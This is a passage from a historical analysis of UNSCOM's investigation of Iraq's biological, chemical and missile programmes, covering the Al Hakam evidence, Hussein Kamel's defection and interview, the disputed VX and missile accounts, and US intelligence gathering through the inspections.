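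Al Hakam now looked more suspicious. Its original design had costly safety features that a feed factory did not need, including an elaborate air filtration system for the animal house. According to a potential supplier, Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked to see the ventilation plan, it said that page had been lost. No foreign contractor or supplier had visited the site. Iraq had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, to show a different destination. Iraq described Al Hakam as one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world but could not produce any public announcement of it.

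A year earlier, inspectors had cleared Al Hakam because it had too little containment, but UNSCOM was now citing containment features as grounds for suspicion. Both observations could be correct, since the plant could have had less containment than experts expected of a weapons factory but more than animal feed production required. The 1994 team had asked whether the plant met the standards for handling pathogens, while UNSCOM's analysts asked whether Iraq's explanation for the plant fitted its design and history.

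After the autumn review, inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and examined ten priority sites where Iraq's declarations differed most from what earlier teams had found. UNSCOM had meant to build its monitoring on Iraq's declarations, but in biology it now relied more on its own findings. This took so many people that UNSCOM could do it at only a few sites.

In its 1996 summary, UNSCOM called the conclusions it had reached by February 1995 "unequivocal": Iraq had produced biological weapons, had built Al Hakam for that purpose and had operated it before January 1991. But UNSCOM wrote this after Iraq had confessed, and its April 1995 report is more cautious. UNMOVIC's later review says the inspectors had enough evidence by 1995 to suggest that Iraq had made agents in bulk and "possibly" put them into weapons. The inspectors therefore suspected that Iraq had filled weapons before Kamel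 left, but they had not proved it.

### The confrontation and the first admission

UNSCOM presented its conclusions to Iraq in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. In March, Iraq submitted a new "full, final and complete disclosure" that still described a programme of ten people. UNSCOM saw no point in checking the disclosure, according to its next six-monthly report, the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995).

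The evidence mattered because Iraq wanted sanctions lifted. In March at least two Security Council members were beginning to press for this, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, published the following year. The growth medium and the forged documents convinced those members that Iraq was hiding a major programme. In April Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, reported that he could not be sure the biological monitoring covered everything it should. He later credited his scientists, including the British expert David Kelly, with making that report possible, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

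At the end of May, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered Ekéus a deal. He wanted UNSCOM to declare the chemical and missile files closed and the monitoring system operational, and the IAEA to close the nuclear file. If the prospects for lifting sanctions then looked good, Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June. Meanwhile, Iraqi officials refused to meet the biological experts who had come with Ekéus.

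In June Ekéus reported that UNSCOM had completed most of its work on chemical weapons and missiles, but that some questions remained and Iraq had still not disclosed its biological programme. When he arrived in Baghdad on 30 June, Aziz told him that the report was positive enough for Iraq to proceed. The next day, in a brief oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme from April 1986 to September 1990. It said it had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam but denied putting either into weapons.

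In its *Chronology of Main Events*, UNSCOM credited Iraq's admission to its own investigations and "irrefutable evidence", while Aziz pointed to the favourable parts of the June report. Each had an interest in its own explanation, but the two are compatible. The evidence made it hard for Iraq to get sanctions lifted while it denied the programme, and the hope of relief gave it a reason to concede something. Kamel was still a minister in Baghdad when Iraq made the admission.

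Iraq conceded as little as it could. In the second half of July, an UNSCOM team reviewed a draft of the written declaration in Baghdad and found that Iraq had left out whatever would point to filled weapons or to the involvement of the armed forces. The team also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and growth medium use so that the missing 17 tonnes would seem to be accounted for. UNSCOM had published its balance in April, so Iraq knew what total it had to reach. A declaration that matched the total was therefore much weaker evidence of honesty.

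The inspectors urged Iraq not to submit the draft, but Iraq delivered it to Ekéus on 4 August without following UNSCOM's suggestions. UNSCOM still regarded the declaration as a breakthrough, because Iraq now acknowledged in writing that the programme had been offensive. UNSCOM began to check the details.

Meanwhile, relations were getting worse. On 17 July Saddam Hussein had threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and a few days later his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. Aziz repeated the threat to Ekéus on 5 August and asked him to pass it on to the Council. Ekéus reached New York on 7 August.

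### Kamel's departure and the second admission

Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad that day and arrived in Amman, Jordan, on 8 August. From 1987 he had directly controlled the research centre that ran the biological programme, so Iraq had to assume that he would reveal what he knew.

Iraq began to change its story before UNSCOM had met Kamel. On 13 August Ekéus received a letter from the oil minister, General Amer Rashid, inviting him back to Baghdad. Rashid wrote that Kamel had hidden important information from the inspectors and had ordered technical staff not to tell Rashid or Aziz about it. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline.

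On 17 August, in Baghdad, Iraq told Ekéus to disregard the declaration it had given him less than two weeks earlier. It now admitted filling 166 aerial bombs and 25 warheads for its Al Hussein missiles, a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud. By Iraq's account, 100 of the bombs and 13 of the warheads held botulinum toxin, 50 bombs and 10 warheads held anthrax, and the remaining 16 bombs and 2 warheads held aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. Iraq had begun filling weapons on a large scale in December 1990 and kept them at four locations during the Gulf War. UNMOVIC's later review puts the number of bombs at 157.

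Iraq also named two production sites that inspectors had not suspected, the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah. It declared that it had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax in all. It said it had unilaterally destroyed all the weapons and remaining agent in 1991. UNSCOM warned the Security Council that this account rested entirely on Iraq's new declarations, which inspectors had not yet verified.

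The admission also undermined UNSCOM's accounts of chemical weapons, because Iraq had previously declared the same bombs and warheads as chemical munitions and UNSCOM had counted them that way. UNSCOM's total number of munitions could therefore be right even though Iraq had lied about what was in them.

### The documents at the farm

On 20 August, at the end of his visit, Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had given him much new information but no documents to support it. Shortly afterwards, as his team prepared to leave for the airfield, Rashid asked him to stop on the way at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel.

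In a locked chicken house, the team found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes, photographs and some forbidden weapon components. The boxes held well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme. UNSCOM called the discovery one of the most significant breakthroughs of its four years in Iraq.

The papers disproved Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all such records in 1991. Iraqi officials now said that in the summer of that year a "high authority" had ordered the weapons sites to pack up their important technical documents, and that security agencies had collected them without giving receipts. If this is true, the Iraqi state had arranged to preserve the documents, whoever later put them in the chicken house. Kamel denied hiding them there.

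The collection did not include the headquarters files of the military industries or the archives of the Ministry of Defence, and UNSCOM believed that Iraq was still holding back records of production and foreign purchases. The biological papers appeared to be only a fraction of what the programme had produced. Some of the studies in them differed significantly from what Iraqi scientists had told the inspectors, and the scientists described other studies that did not appear in the papers.

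### The interview in Amman

Ekéus travelled home through Jordan and met Kamel for about three hours on the evening of 22 August. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM and an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court also attended. Smidovich's notes survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

Zifferero began with the nuclear programme. Kamel confirmed that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiyah, although Iraq still insisted that the work had been done at Tuwaitha. He said that nuclear work had stopped but that blueprints survived on microfiche. He also mentioned buried equipment that workers had recently dug up at a new site called Sodash. When Zifferero raised the crash programme of August 1990 to use reactor fuel for a bomb, Kamel denied that it had existed, even though Iraq had acknowledged it. Kamel said that a document supposedly sent to him was a forgery,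 and Zifferero agreed.

On biological weapons, Kamel mostly confirmed what the inspectors already knew. Ekéus started by explaining a diagram of the programme to him. Kamel agreed that Iraq had filled bombs at Muthanna, its main chemical weapons plant, and that it had produced agents at Al Fudaliyah. When asked about missile warheads, he said there had been "very few". Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given Ekéus that number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement is only weak independent confirmation.

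Smidovich then asked whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons and agents. "Nothing remained," Kamel answered. He first said that Iraq had destroyed them after inspections began, and he praised the inspectors for their part in it. When Smidovich objected that UNSCOM had found no traces, Kamel said the destruction had happened before the inspectors came. A moment later he said it had happened in the month they arrived, and that he could not remember the details.

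Kamel also said that Iraq had no prohibited missiles left but had kept blueprints and moulds for making them. He said a special guard force had hidden two Scud launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel called it "the first step to return to production". Kamel sent for a companion, Major Ezzeddin, who recalled that two missile moulds had been hidden on his own farm until 1992.

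Kamel said that Iraq had not intended to use chemical weapons in the Gulf War because it feared nuclear retaliation. He claimed to have ordered their destruction, and then said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." At the end of the meeting he dismissed as jokes the accusations that he had been responsible for the concealment, that he was a CIA agent and that he had hidden the documents on his farm.

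Kamel had told UNSCOM that the weapons were gone but that Iraq had kept some of the means to make missiles again. UNSCOM's October 1995 report described the meeting in two sentences, saying only that UNSCOM had obtained "useful information" from him. Hansard (1995) records a British minister using the same phrase in Parliament that month when asked what the government had learned from the defection. Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons became widely known only years later, after the interview notes leaked. Gilligan, in *Iraq's most senior defector*, reported the claim on BBC radio. Until then, people who relied on the official accounts could cite the defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons without knowing that Kamel had said they no longer existed.

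UNSCOM had good reasons not to accept the claim on Kamel's word alone. He had changed the date of the destruction twice within minutes. He also said that Iraq had ended its programme for VX, a nerve agent, after the war with Iran ended in 1988. UNSCOM concluded in its October report, from documents and later Iraqi admissions, that the programme had continued until December 1990. In a September interview with Time magazine, Kamel denied having met CIA officials. Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, judged that he was almost certainly lying.

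But there was also reason to take Kamel's claim seriously. He told the inspectors that he would work publicly against the Iraqi government, so he had little to gain from making it look less dangerous. He had also volunteered that it was hiding launchers and blueprints. Kamel was right on the main point. UNMOVIC's review later concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agent in 1991, and it found no evidence that biological weapons work had resumed afterwards.

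Ekéus had hoped to question Kamel again after studying the documents from the farm. But in early 1996 Kamel and his brother accepted assurances from Baghdad and went home, where Saddam Hussein's security services killed them, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

### What accounting achieved and what took an insider

Before Kamel left Iraq, UNSCOM had used purchase figures, supplier information, site visits and interviews to work out that Iraq had an offensive programme and that Al Hakam was part of it. Iraq then admitted to producing agents. The inspectors had not established that Iraq had filled weapons with them, how many weapons it had filled, or that it had used Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah.

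Purchase records would have helped little at Al Dawrah. A foreign company had built it as a genuine vaccine plant, so it already had suitable equipment, and Iraq used it to make toxin for only about two months. Inspectors visited several times from September 1991 and recognised that the plant could make biological agents, but they saw no changes to its original design and concluded that it had not made any. They learned about the toxin production only when Iraq told them.

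The filled weapons are a less clear case, because inspectors had seen physical evidence of them without recognising it. In October 1991 UNSCOM's chemical teams supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. Some had black stripes and an unusual internal coating, but the inspectors did not understand their significance. In 1992 they examined fragments of bombs that had held biological agents. Iraq presented the fragments as the remains of chemical weapons, and the inspectors took no samples. After Iraq's admission, laboratories found anthrax DNA in fragments of both bombs and warheads. Samples from waste sites at Al Hakam also contained raised levels of anthrax spores.

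UNMOVIC concluded that a better sampling plan could have improved the chances of exposing the programme earlier, and that more than one laboratory should have tested the samples. It also warned against relying on samples alone, because Iraq had expected sampling and decontaminated its sites. Inspectors might therefore have found evidence of the weapons without an insider, though Kamel's departure led Iraq to admit having them.

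That departure pushed Iraq to disclose more, much as the growth medium figures had. UNSCOM noticed in its missile investigations that Iraq usually gave new information only when it knew inspectors already had it from another source. In July 1995 Iraq admitted roughly what UNSCOM could infer from the growth medium and from Al Hakam. Once Kamel was in Jordan, Iraq could no longer tell what UNSCOM might find out, and it probably decided to disclose the weapons before he could. His testimony cannot have prompted the 17 August admission, because he did not meet the UNSCOM team until five days later.

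The growth medium was also unusually easy to account for, because Iraq had bought it abroad in bulk, it had a limited life, and its declared users needed very little. None of this applied to the bacteria. A single vial can start any number of new cultures, and Iraq had opened 13 of the vials it declared in 1991. UNMOVIC judged it "virtually impossible" to account for everything that might have been grown from them, and the matter was still unresolved when its inspectors left Iraq in 2003.

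## Weapons destroyed in secret and accounts that could not be closed

Missiles and nerve agents do not multiply, so they should have been easier to account for than bacteria. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed large numbers of weapons without inspectors present, in breach of resolution 687. It also destroyed many of the records. When Iraq later said, truthfully, that the weapons were gone, it had little evidence to prove it.

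### Why Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses

The CIA concluded in a review, summarised by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006), that Iraq's leaders had expected the inspections to end within a few weeks. Iraq therefore declared only part of its chemical and missile programmes and said nothing about its biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In late June 1991, after the confrontation at Fallujah, the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA flew to Baghdad to seek assurances that Iraq would comply.

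By Iraq's account, Hussein Kamel gave the order in early July to destroy missiles, launchers, bulk agent, precursors (the chemicals from which agents are made), and bombs and warheads filled with chemical and biological agents. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document from the last weeks of inspections, records Iraqi officials' explanation. They said Iraq had kept the weapons for about two months after the ceasefire resolution because its existence was under threat, and had then destroyed them because they would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". The officials denied any intention to mislead.

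That denial is hard to believe. If Iraq had only wanted to be rid of the weapons, it could have handed them to the inspectors, but handing over an undeclared missile in July would have shown that its April declarations were false. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein, surprised by how thorough the inspectors were, wanted to hide both the weapons and Iraq's failure to cooperate. Time quotes the CIA's judgment that the leadership "appears to have panicked". Iraq did not tell UNSCOM about the destruction until March 1992.

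The CIA also concluded that Iraq had destroyed the records that could have confirmed how it destroyed the weapons. Yet Iraq had kept documents about production technology, which were among the papers from Kamel's farm. UNSCOM asked for the destruction orders and for field reports of how units had carried them out, but Iraq could not, or would not, produce records of what had happened to the weapons.

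Without records, inspectors had to dig up the destruction sites and count fragments. This worked fairly well for missile bodies, and UNSCOM eventually accounted for nearly all the missiles Iraq had imported. It worked less well for bombs. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of its R-400 aerial bombs on its own, but about 500 of them were too badly broken up to count, according to UNSCOM (1999). Liquids were even harder to verify. Iraq claimed to have destroyed over 500 tonnes of missile propellant, but inspectors could not confirm the quantity from metal fragments.

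Nor did missing records show whether Iraq was lying. A country that had destroyed its weapons and papers would have no records to show, and a country that had hidden both would show none either:

P(no records | weapons destroyed in secret) ≈ P(no records | weapons hidden)

The missing records, like the fruitless searches before 1991, should hardly have changed anyone's view. Inspectors and governments therefore relied on what they already thought of Iraq, and by then Iraq had given them many reasons to think badly of it.

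### The missile count: 89 and 83

In 1992 Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles of prohibited range the previous summer. UNSCOM's experts worked out in 1995 that it had destroyed only 83, and Iraq admitted that it had overstated the number.

Iraq needed the extra six to make its accounts balance. UNSCOM knew roughly how many missiles Iraq had imported, and every one had to appear somewhere:

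imported = fired or tested + destroyed with inspectors + destroyed in secret + still held

Iraq did not want to declare some engine and flight tests because they would have revealed its effort to build its own Scud-type missiles. But if it left out the six missiles used in those tests, its accounts would come up short and inspectors would suspect it of hiding missiles. Iraq apparently made the total come out right by adding the six to the number it said it had destroyed in secret, which no inspectors had been present to count. The six missiles probably no longer existed, so a search for them would have found nothing, even though Iraq's explanation of what had happened to them was false.

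In August 1995 Iraq admitted that it had assembled Scud-type engines from imported and locally made parts. This cast doubt on the whole missile account, because the number of missiles Iraq had imported no longer limited how many it could have had. In October UNSCOM reported that it had "no firm basis" for a reliable count. It also found that Iraq had falsified its warhead figures to hide work on chemical and biological warheads and on warheads that separated from the missile in flight.

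UNSCOM never fully verified Iraq's account of the weapons it destroyed in secret. Iraq's inventory of the destroyed missiles listed seven that were made in Iraq and held by the army in 1991, but inspectors found no remains of them, or of about 50 conventional warheads. Physical evidence at one site contradicted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads together, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some of them past the declared destruction date in July 1991. This contradiction is stronger evidence than a missing record, but it shows only that Iraq kept warheads for some time after that date, not that it still had them in 1999.

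Even the occupation of Iraq did not produce complete proof. In a January 2005 review, the CIA judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining Scud-type missiles in 1991, but the agency had found no definitive evidence. Iraq may also have had less to hide than inspectors feared. UNMOVIC later wrote in *Examples of lessons learned*, a review of its work, that Iraq had been unable to produce liquid-propellant missile engines domestically.

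### VX and the reversal of 1995

Iraq's account of VX changed more than its missile figures did. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on the nerve agent. In March 1995 it still described the work as laboratory-scale, but added that it had run from April 1987 to September 1988 and had ended because the product was poor and unstable.

In June 1995, while this version still stood, UNSCOM reported that most of the chemical and missile work was complete. It withdrew that assessment within four months. Papers from the farm showed that the VX programme had started by May 1985 and continued until December 1990. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale and had found a way to keep it stable. One document from 1989 proposed a strategic reserve of a compound one step short of VX, to be converted when needed. Other papers showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases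 for the Muthanna plant.

When inspectors returned for technical talks in September, Iraqi officials first insisted that the March declaration was complete, then conceded that it was not after the inspectors confronted them with the documents. UNSCOM declared the existing chemical balances invalid and told the Security Council in October that it could not rule out stocks of VX.

UNSCOM was right to withdraw the June assessment because it had rested on false declarations. But that assessment was more accurate than the October one about what Iraq still had. The CIA's postwar review of the chemical programme concluded that in mid-1991 Iraq had abandoned its efforts to keep a hidden chemical weapons capacity. The papers from the farm corrected the record of the 1980s and also made people more suspicious about the present.

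In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and destroyed all of it in 1991. Inspectors now had several figures for VX, which measured different things:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 400 tonnes | VX that Iraq could have made from its stocks of two precursors |
| About 90 tonnes | VX that Iraq could have made from the 65 tonnes of another precursor, choline, that it admitted producing in 1990 |
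| 3.9 tonnes | VX that Iraq said it had made |
| No stockpile | VX that the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion |

The largest figure is about a hundred times the amount Iraq declared, but it refers to chemicals Iraq had held, not weapons. Using them would have required production facilities, time and a decision to proceed. UNSCOM still had reason to ask about them because it had no conclusive proof that Iraq had disposed of the choline or the other two precursors.

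Inspectors tried to settle the question by chemical analysis. They found traces of VX breakdown products on production equipment only in 1997, after they had identified the plant. In 1998 they sampled fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with any chemical agent. One laboratory found VX breakdown products, and Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested other fragments and all found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible trace of nerve agent, which was not necessarily VX. Experts who met in October 1998 judged that the results conflicted with Iraq's account.

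The laboratory dispute was about whether Iraq had filled warheads with VX before 1991. If it had, it was still lying in 1998, which would make its other statements less credible. But traces on a scrap of metal buried for seven years could not show whether any VX survived.

### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

UNSCOM's January 1999 survey listed VX among its priority issues. It called the degree of verification "not satisfactory" because Iraq had provided documents on production in 1988 but no verifiable evidence for 1990. UNSCOM asked for clarifications, technical meetings and more field work, but did not say that Iraq had VX.

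In the same month, a joint US intelligence report stated that Iraq "possesses chemical agent stockpiles" that were ready for use or could be made so, but that their "size, location, nature, and condition" were unknown. In December 2000 another assessment put the chemical stockpile at 100 tons or less and judged that Iraq "retains stockpiles of chemical and biological agents and munitions". Senators Pat Roberts, Orrin Hatch and Saxby Chambliss quoted both documents in comments attached to the Senate committee's 2006 report and pointed out that postwar findings had proved the assessments wrong.

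These assessments were about chemical agents in general, not VX in particular, and the agencies also had intelligence that UNSCOM did not publish. But a stockpile of unknown size, location, type and condition looks very much like the amount left unexplained in an account. An analyst who had seen the stockpile, or had a good source who had seen it, would probably know at least one of these details.

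In August 2002 a CIA assessment, *Iraq: Expanding WMD Capabilities Pose Growing Threat*, stated that Saddam had "maintained the chemical weapons effort" since inspections ended in 1998. This was a claim about current activity, which accounting for materials from the 1980s could not establish. In March 2003, days before the invasion, UNMOVIC still described the problem as unfinished accounting. It had reviewed about 100 unresolved issues and grouped them into 29 clusters. It explained that an issue could be unresolved because convincing evidence was lacking or, "in a few cases", because evidence conflicted with what Iraq said. UNMOVIC then put VX on its list of key remaining disarmament tasks.

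The difference between the two phrases can be written out. Inspectors calculate what is unaccounted for from declared and verified figures, while a hidden stock depends on what really happened:

unaccounted for = declared total − verified use − verified destruction − known holdings

hidden stock = true total − actual use − actual destruction − accidental losses − known holdings

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

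unaccounted for − hidden stock = (declared total − true total) + unverified use + unverified destruction + accidental losses

If Iraq made 3.9 tonnes of VX and poured it all away with nobody watching, all 3.9 tonnes would be unaccounted for even though none was hidden. Missing records alone can therefore leave a large amount unaccounted for.

The amount unaccounted for can also understate what a country has hidden. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it. If the document was right, Iraq could have had thousands more bombs left in 1991 than anyone had calculated. The amount unaccounted for is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a country has hidden.

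Governments had reason to worry about the weapons left unaccounted for. Iraq said that shortly after the Gulf War it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site. After seven years, the agent in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure, so the 550 shells, if they existed, would probably still have worked.

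UNSCOM had itself encouraged treating missing proof as grounds for suspicion. It wrote that if Iraq could not settle the priority issues, this "would point to more ominous explanations" for the other gaps. That inference would have been fair for a country with good records and a reason to hide them, but it was much weaker for one that might have burned its records in 1991. UNMOVIC was more careful. Its document set out what Iraq could do to resolve each cluster of issues, partly to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the first ones. UNMOVIC also accepted that some issues might never be settled, and suggested that stronger monitoring could then partly make up for the lack of confidence.

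### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 to 2003. Revealing more about their weapons programmes made sanctions less likely to end, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place.

As long as Iraq claimed that its VX work had not gone beyond laboratory research, inspectors could find purchases that did not fit the claim and refuse to close the account. When Iraq admitted industrial production, it also proved that its declarations since 1991 had been false. Inspectors then had to ask what else was false, so they reopened other accounts and asked for more documents. A final, complete confession would have looked to them much like the earlier, incomplete ones. Records could have shown the difference, but Iraq had destroyed many of them and was slow to hand over some it still had.

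The CIA came to a similar view in *Misreading Intentions* (National Security Archive, 2012), one of a series of papers re-examining its prewar judgements. The agency judged that Kamel's defection had convinced Iraq's leaders that they could not keep up widespread deception. They released the hidden documents in what the CIA called "a genuine attempt to come clean", but planted them at Kamel's farm to blame him. Iraq made a fuller declaration in February 1996 and expected credit for it. Inspectors and American analysts instead saw proof of how much Iraq had been able to hide, and they searched harder.

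According to a later CIA review, Iraq's major concealment ended in 1995, but analysts missed the change. They had grown used to a pattern of "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq lied until it was caught and then conceded a little. The review faulted them for not seeing events as a "paranoid dictatorship" would, and described how strongly a proven record of deception influences any analyst who later studies it.

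Inspectors at the time had better grounds for distrust than this account suggests. Iraq released the papers with a false story about who had hidden them, and a few weeks later its officials were again defending a false declaration on VX. From New York, inspectors could not easily tell a government that had decided to tell the truth, but did so slowly and blamed a defector, from one that was still lying. When the CIA wrote, it also had captured documents and prisoners to question, which UNSCOM never had.

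Scholars disagree about how much Iraq's own cheating explains. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) puts more weight on the United States' inability to convince Iraq that compliance would end the punishment. If sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did, it faced no real dilemma, because disclosure would hurt it and bring no reward. Saddam seems to have come to this view. According to *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont 2023), he told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

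In the first half of 1995, though, Iraq may still have had a way out of sanctions. Some Security Council members wanted to ease them, and UNSCOM was reporting progress. Iraq was itself responsible for the false declarations that were exposed that August. Afterwards the American position probably mattered more, because Iraq had fewer secrets left to disclose and even less reason to expect a reward for disclosing them.

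### Officials who did not carry out the policy

Braut-Hegghammer adds that "pervasive principal-agent problems" made the dilemma worse. These arise when a leader depends on subordinates who know things the leader does not, or who have different interests. As Helfont summarises her work, Saddam and other senior figures struggled to get their policies across to lower officials, and different parts of the government contradicted one another.

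UNSCOM saw something like this in 1995. In April it told Iraq to stop using certain machines bought for banned missile work. Staff at the plants apparently ignored the instruction, and UNSCOM's cameras recorded them making parts with the machines. Iraq also tried to delay the machines' destruction, so the staff may have been doing what Baghdad wanted. An inspector watching the video could not tell whether they were doing that or disobeying Baghdad.

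Fear would have had a similar effect. For four years the state had required engineers and site managers to lie to inspectors. A new order to tell the truth might have been sincere, or a test of loyalty, or a policy that the leadership would reverse after the next quarrel with the UN. An official who admitted keeping a forbidden document could also expect to be asked why he had not handed it over earlier. Keeping quiet was often safer for him, even when it harmed Iraq's case.

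At the UN in February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted messages in which Iraqi officers ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived. He presented this as a cover-up of existing weapons. According to Helfont, internal Iraqi records show that the government feared inspectors would find residue from a long-ended programme and treat it as evidence of a current one. Because Iraq had lied about its programmes for years, even removing old traces made it look guilty.

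### The theory that Saddam was bluffing Iran

After the invasion many people accepted a different explanation, that Saddam had tried to deter Iran by leaving the world unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons. The idea had several sources. Saddam told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in captivity, that he feared an Iranian invasion. An Iraqi general told American researchers that Saddam had practised "deterrence by doubt". The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam's "perceived requirement to bluff" had made it too dangerous to reveal clearly that Iraq was disarmed. The Senate committee repeated this in its conclusions.

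The CIA's review, summarised in the same Senate report, reached a different conclusion. It found no evidence of a concerted effort by Iraq to keep its neighbours believing it had weapons, only a general wish to project power.

The Iraqi records give the bluff theory little support. American forces and Iraqi dissidents captured millions of pages of government and party papers, and Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace of a strategy of bluffing in them. The general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Western press reports had influenced him and that Saddam had never signalled that he had weapons. Saddam also told his own leadership the truth, saying at a closed meeting in the late 1990s, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

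That remark does not rule out a bluff, because a leader can tell his ministers the truth while bluffing a foreign enemy. Some senior officials apparently still suspected after the war that Iraq had hidden weapons, so not everyone had believed him. The lack of evidence for a bluff in the files does not rule one out either. The Iraq Survey Group believed Saddam intended to revive the weapons programmes after sanctions, but it found no written plan to do so and attributed the intention to him alone. He could have kept a bluff to himself in the same way.

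The stronger objection is that a bluff works only if its audience hears it, and Iraq's government said publicly for about a decade that it had no banned weapons and pressed UNSCOM to confirm this. The CIA also argued that an operation large enough to conceal active programmes should have left at least passing references in files that recorded genocide and the use of chemical weapons. At some point, it wrote, "absence of evidence does indeed become the evidence of absence". This argument is weaker against the Iran theory, because a bluff that one man kept to himself would leave fewer traces than an active weapons programme.

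Saddam may still have seen some benefit in Iran's uncertainty without having set out to create it. The records can be explained without a stronger version of the theory, and much of the obstruction in the late 1990s has a simpler explanation. UNSCOM wanted to examine the Special Security Organization, which had run the concealment and which Saddam also relied on to protect him from a coup.

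## Espionage through inspections and the end of UNSCOM

UNSCOM depended on help from foreign governments to investigate the Special Security Organization and the rest of Iraq's concealment effort. It depended most on the United States, which was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies also used the inspections to collect information for themselves.

### What governments supplied

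UNSCOM began without a formal budget. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, governments lent it almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors and paid their salaries. They also donated vehicles and six helicopters with crews. The United States provided the U-2 surveillance plane, repainted in UN colours, and member states supplied nearly all of UNSCOM's satellite pictures and the experts to interpret them. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, which let it start paying for some of what it had borrowed.

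In the early years, many countries sent UNSCOM their best experts for free. Few people had experience producing chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and they came from a handful of states. But inspectors paid by their governments could have divided loyalties. Rolf Ekéus, who then headed UNSCOM, recalled in an interview for the Washington Post investigation *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) that American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington during one 1991 inspection until he stopped them.

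After Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, UNSCOM began gathering its own intelligence with methods normally used by national intelligence services. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led its concealment investigations, says in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that until then it had only assessed what governments gave it.

### Two eavesdropping operations

In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio scanners that picked up the coded conversations of Saddam's innermost security forces. UNSCOM had the recordings delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which was meant to overhear Iraqis directing the concealment. In 1998 an American device sent intercepts by satellite to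 the US National Security Agency, which passed some back to UNSCOM (Irish Times, *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*).

Gellman also describes an operation that UNSCOM had not authorised. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began to transmit pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, so that inspectors no longer had to drive out and collect tapes. The American technicians who built and maintained the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages travelled in narrow beams that aircraft and satellites had trouble intercepting. An UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in Iraqi troop rotations.

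American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and reported them to Tehran. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the National Security Agency for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

The US government acknowledged only part of this. In January 1999 officials said the United States had received intelligence as a by-product of the inspections, but denied that this was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). Officials also confirmed that they had helped to intercept the security forces' radio, but they never confirmed the hidden antennas, a distinction Springer draws in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

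Gellman based his account of the antennas on documents and unnamed government employees. Ekéus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything extra. In January a senior American official had denied placing US agents on UN teams. When Gellman asked in March, spokesmen for the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department would not repeat that denial. Their refusal makes his account more believable but does not prove it.

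Ritter went further, alleging that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. He did not offer proof of all his claims. A White House spokesman said that the United States had not used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM for "regime-change activities".

### The dispute over sensitive sites

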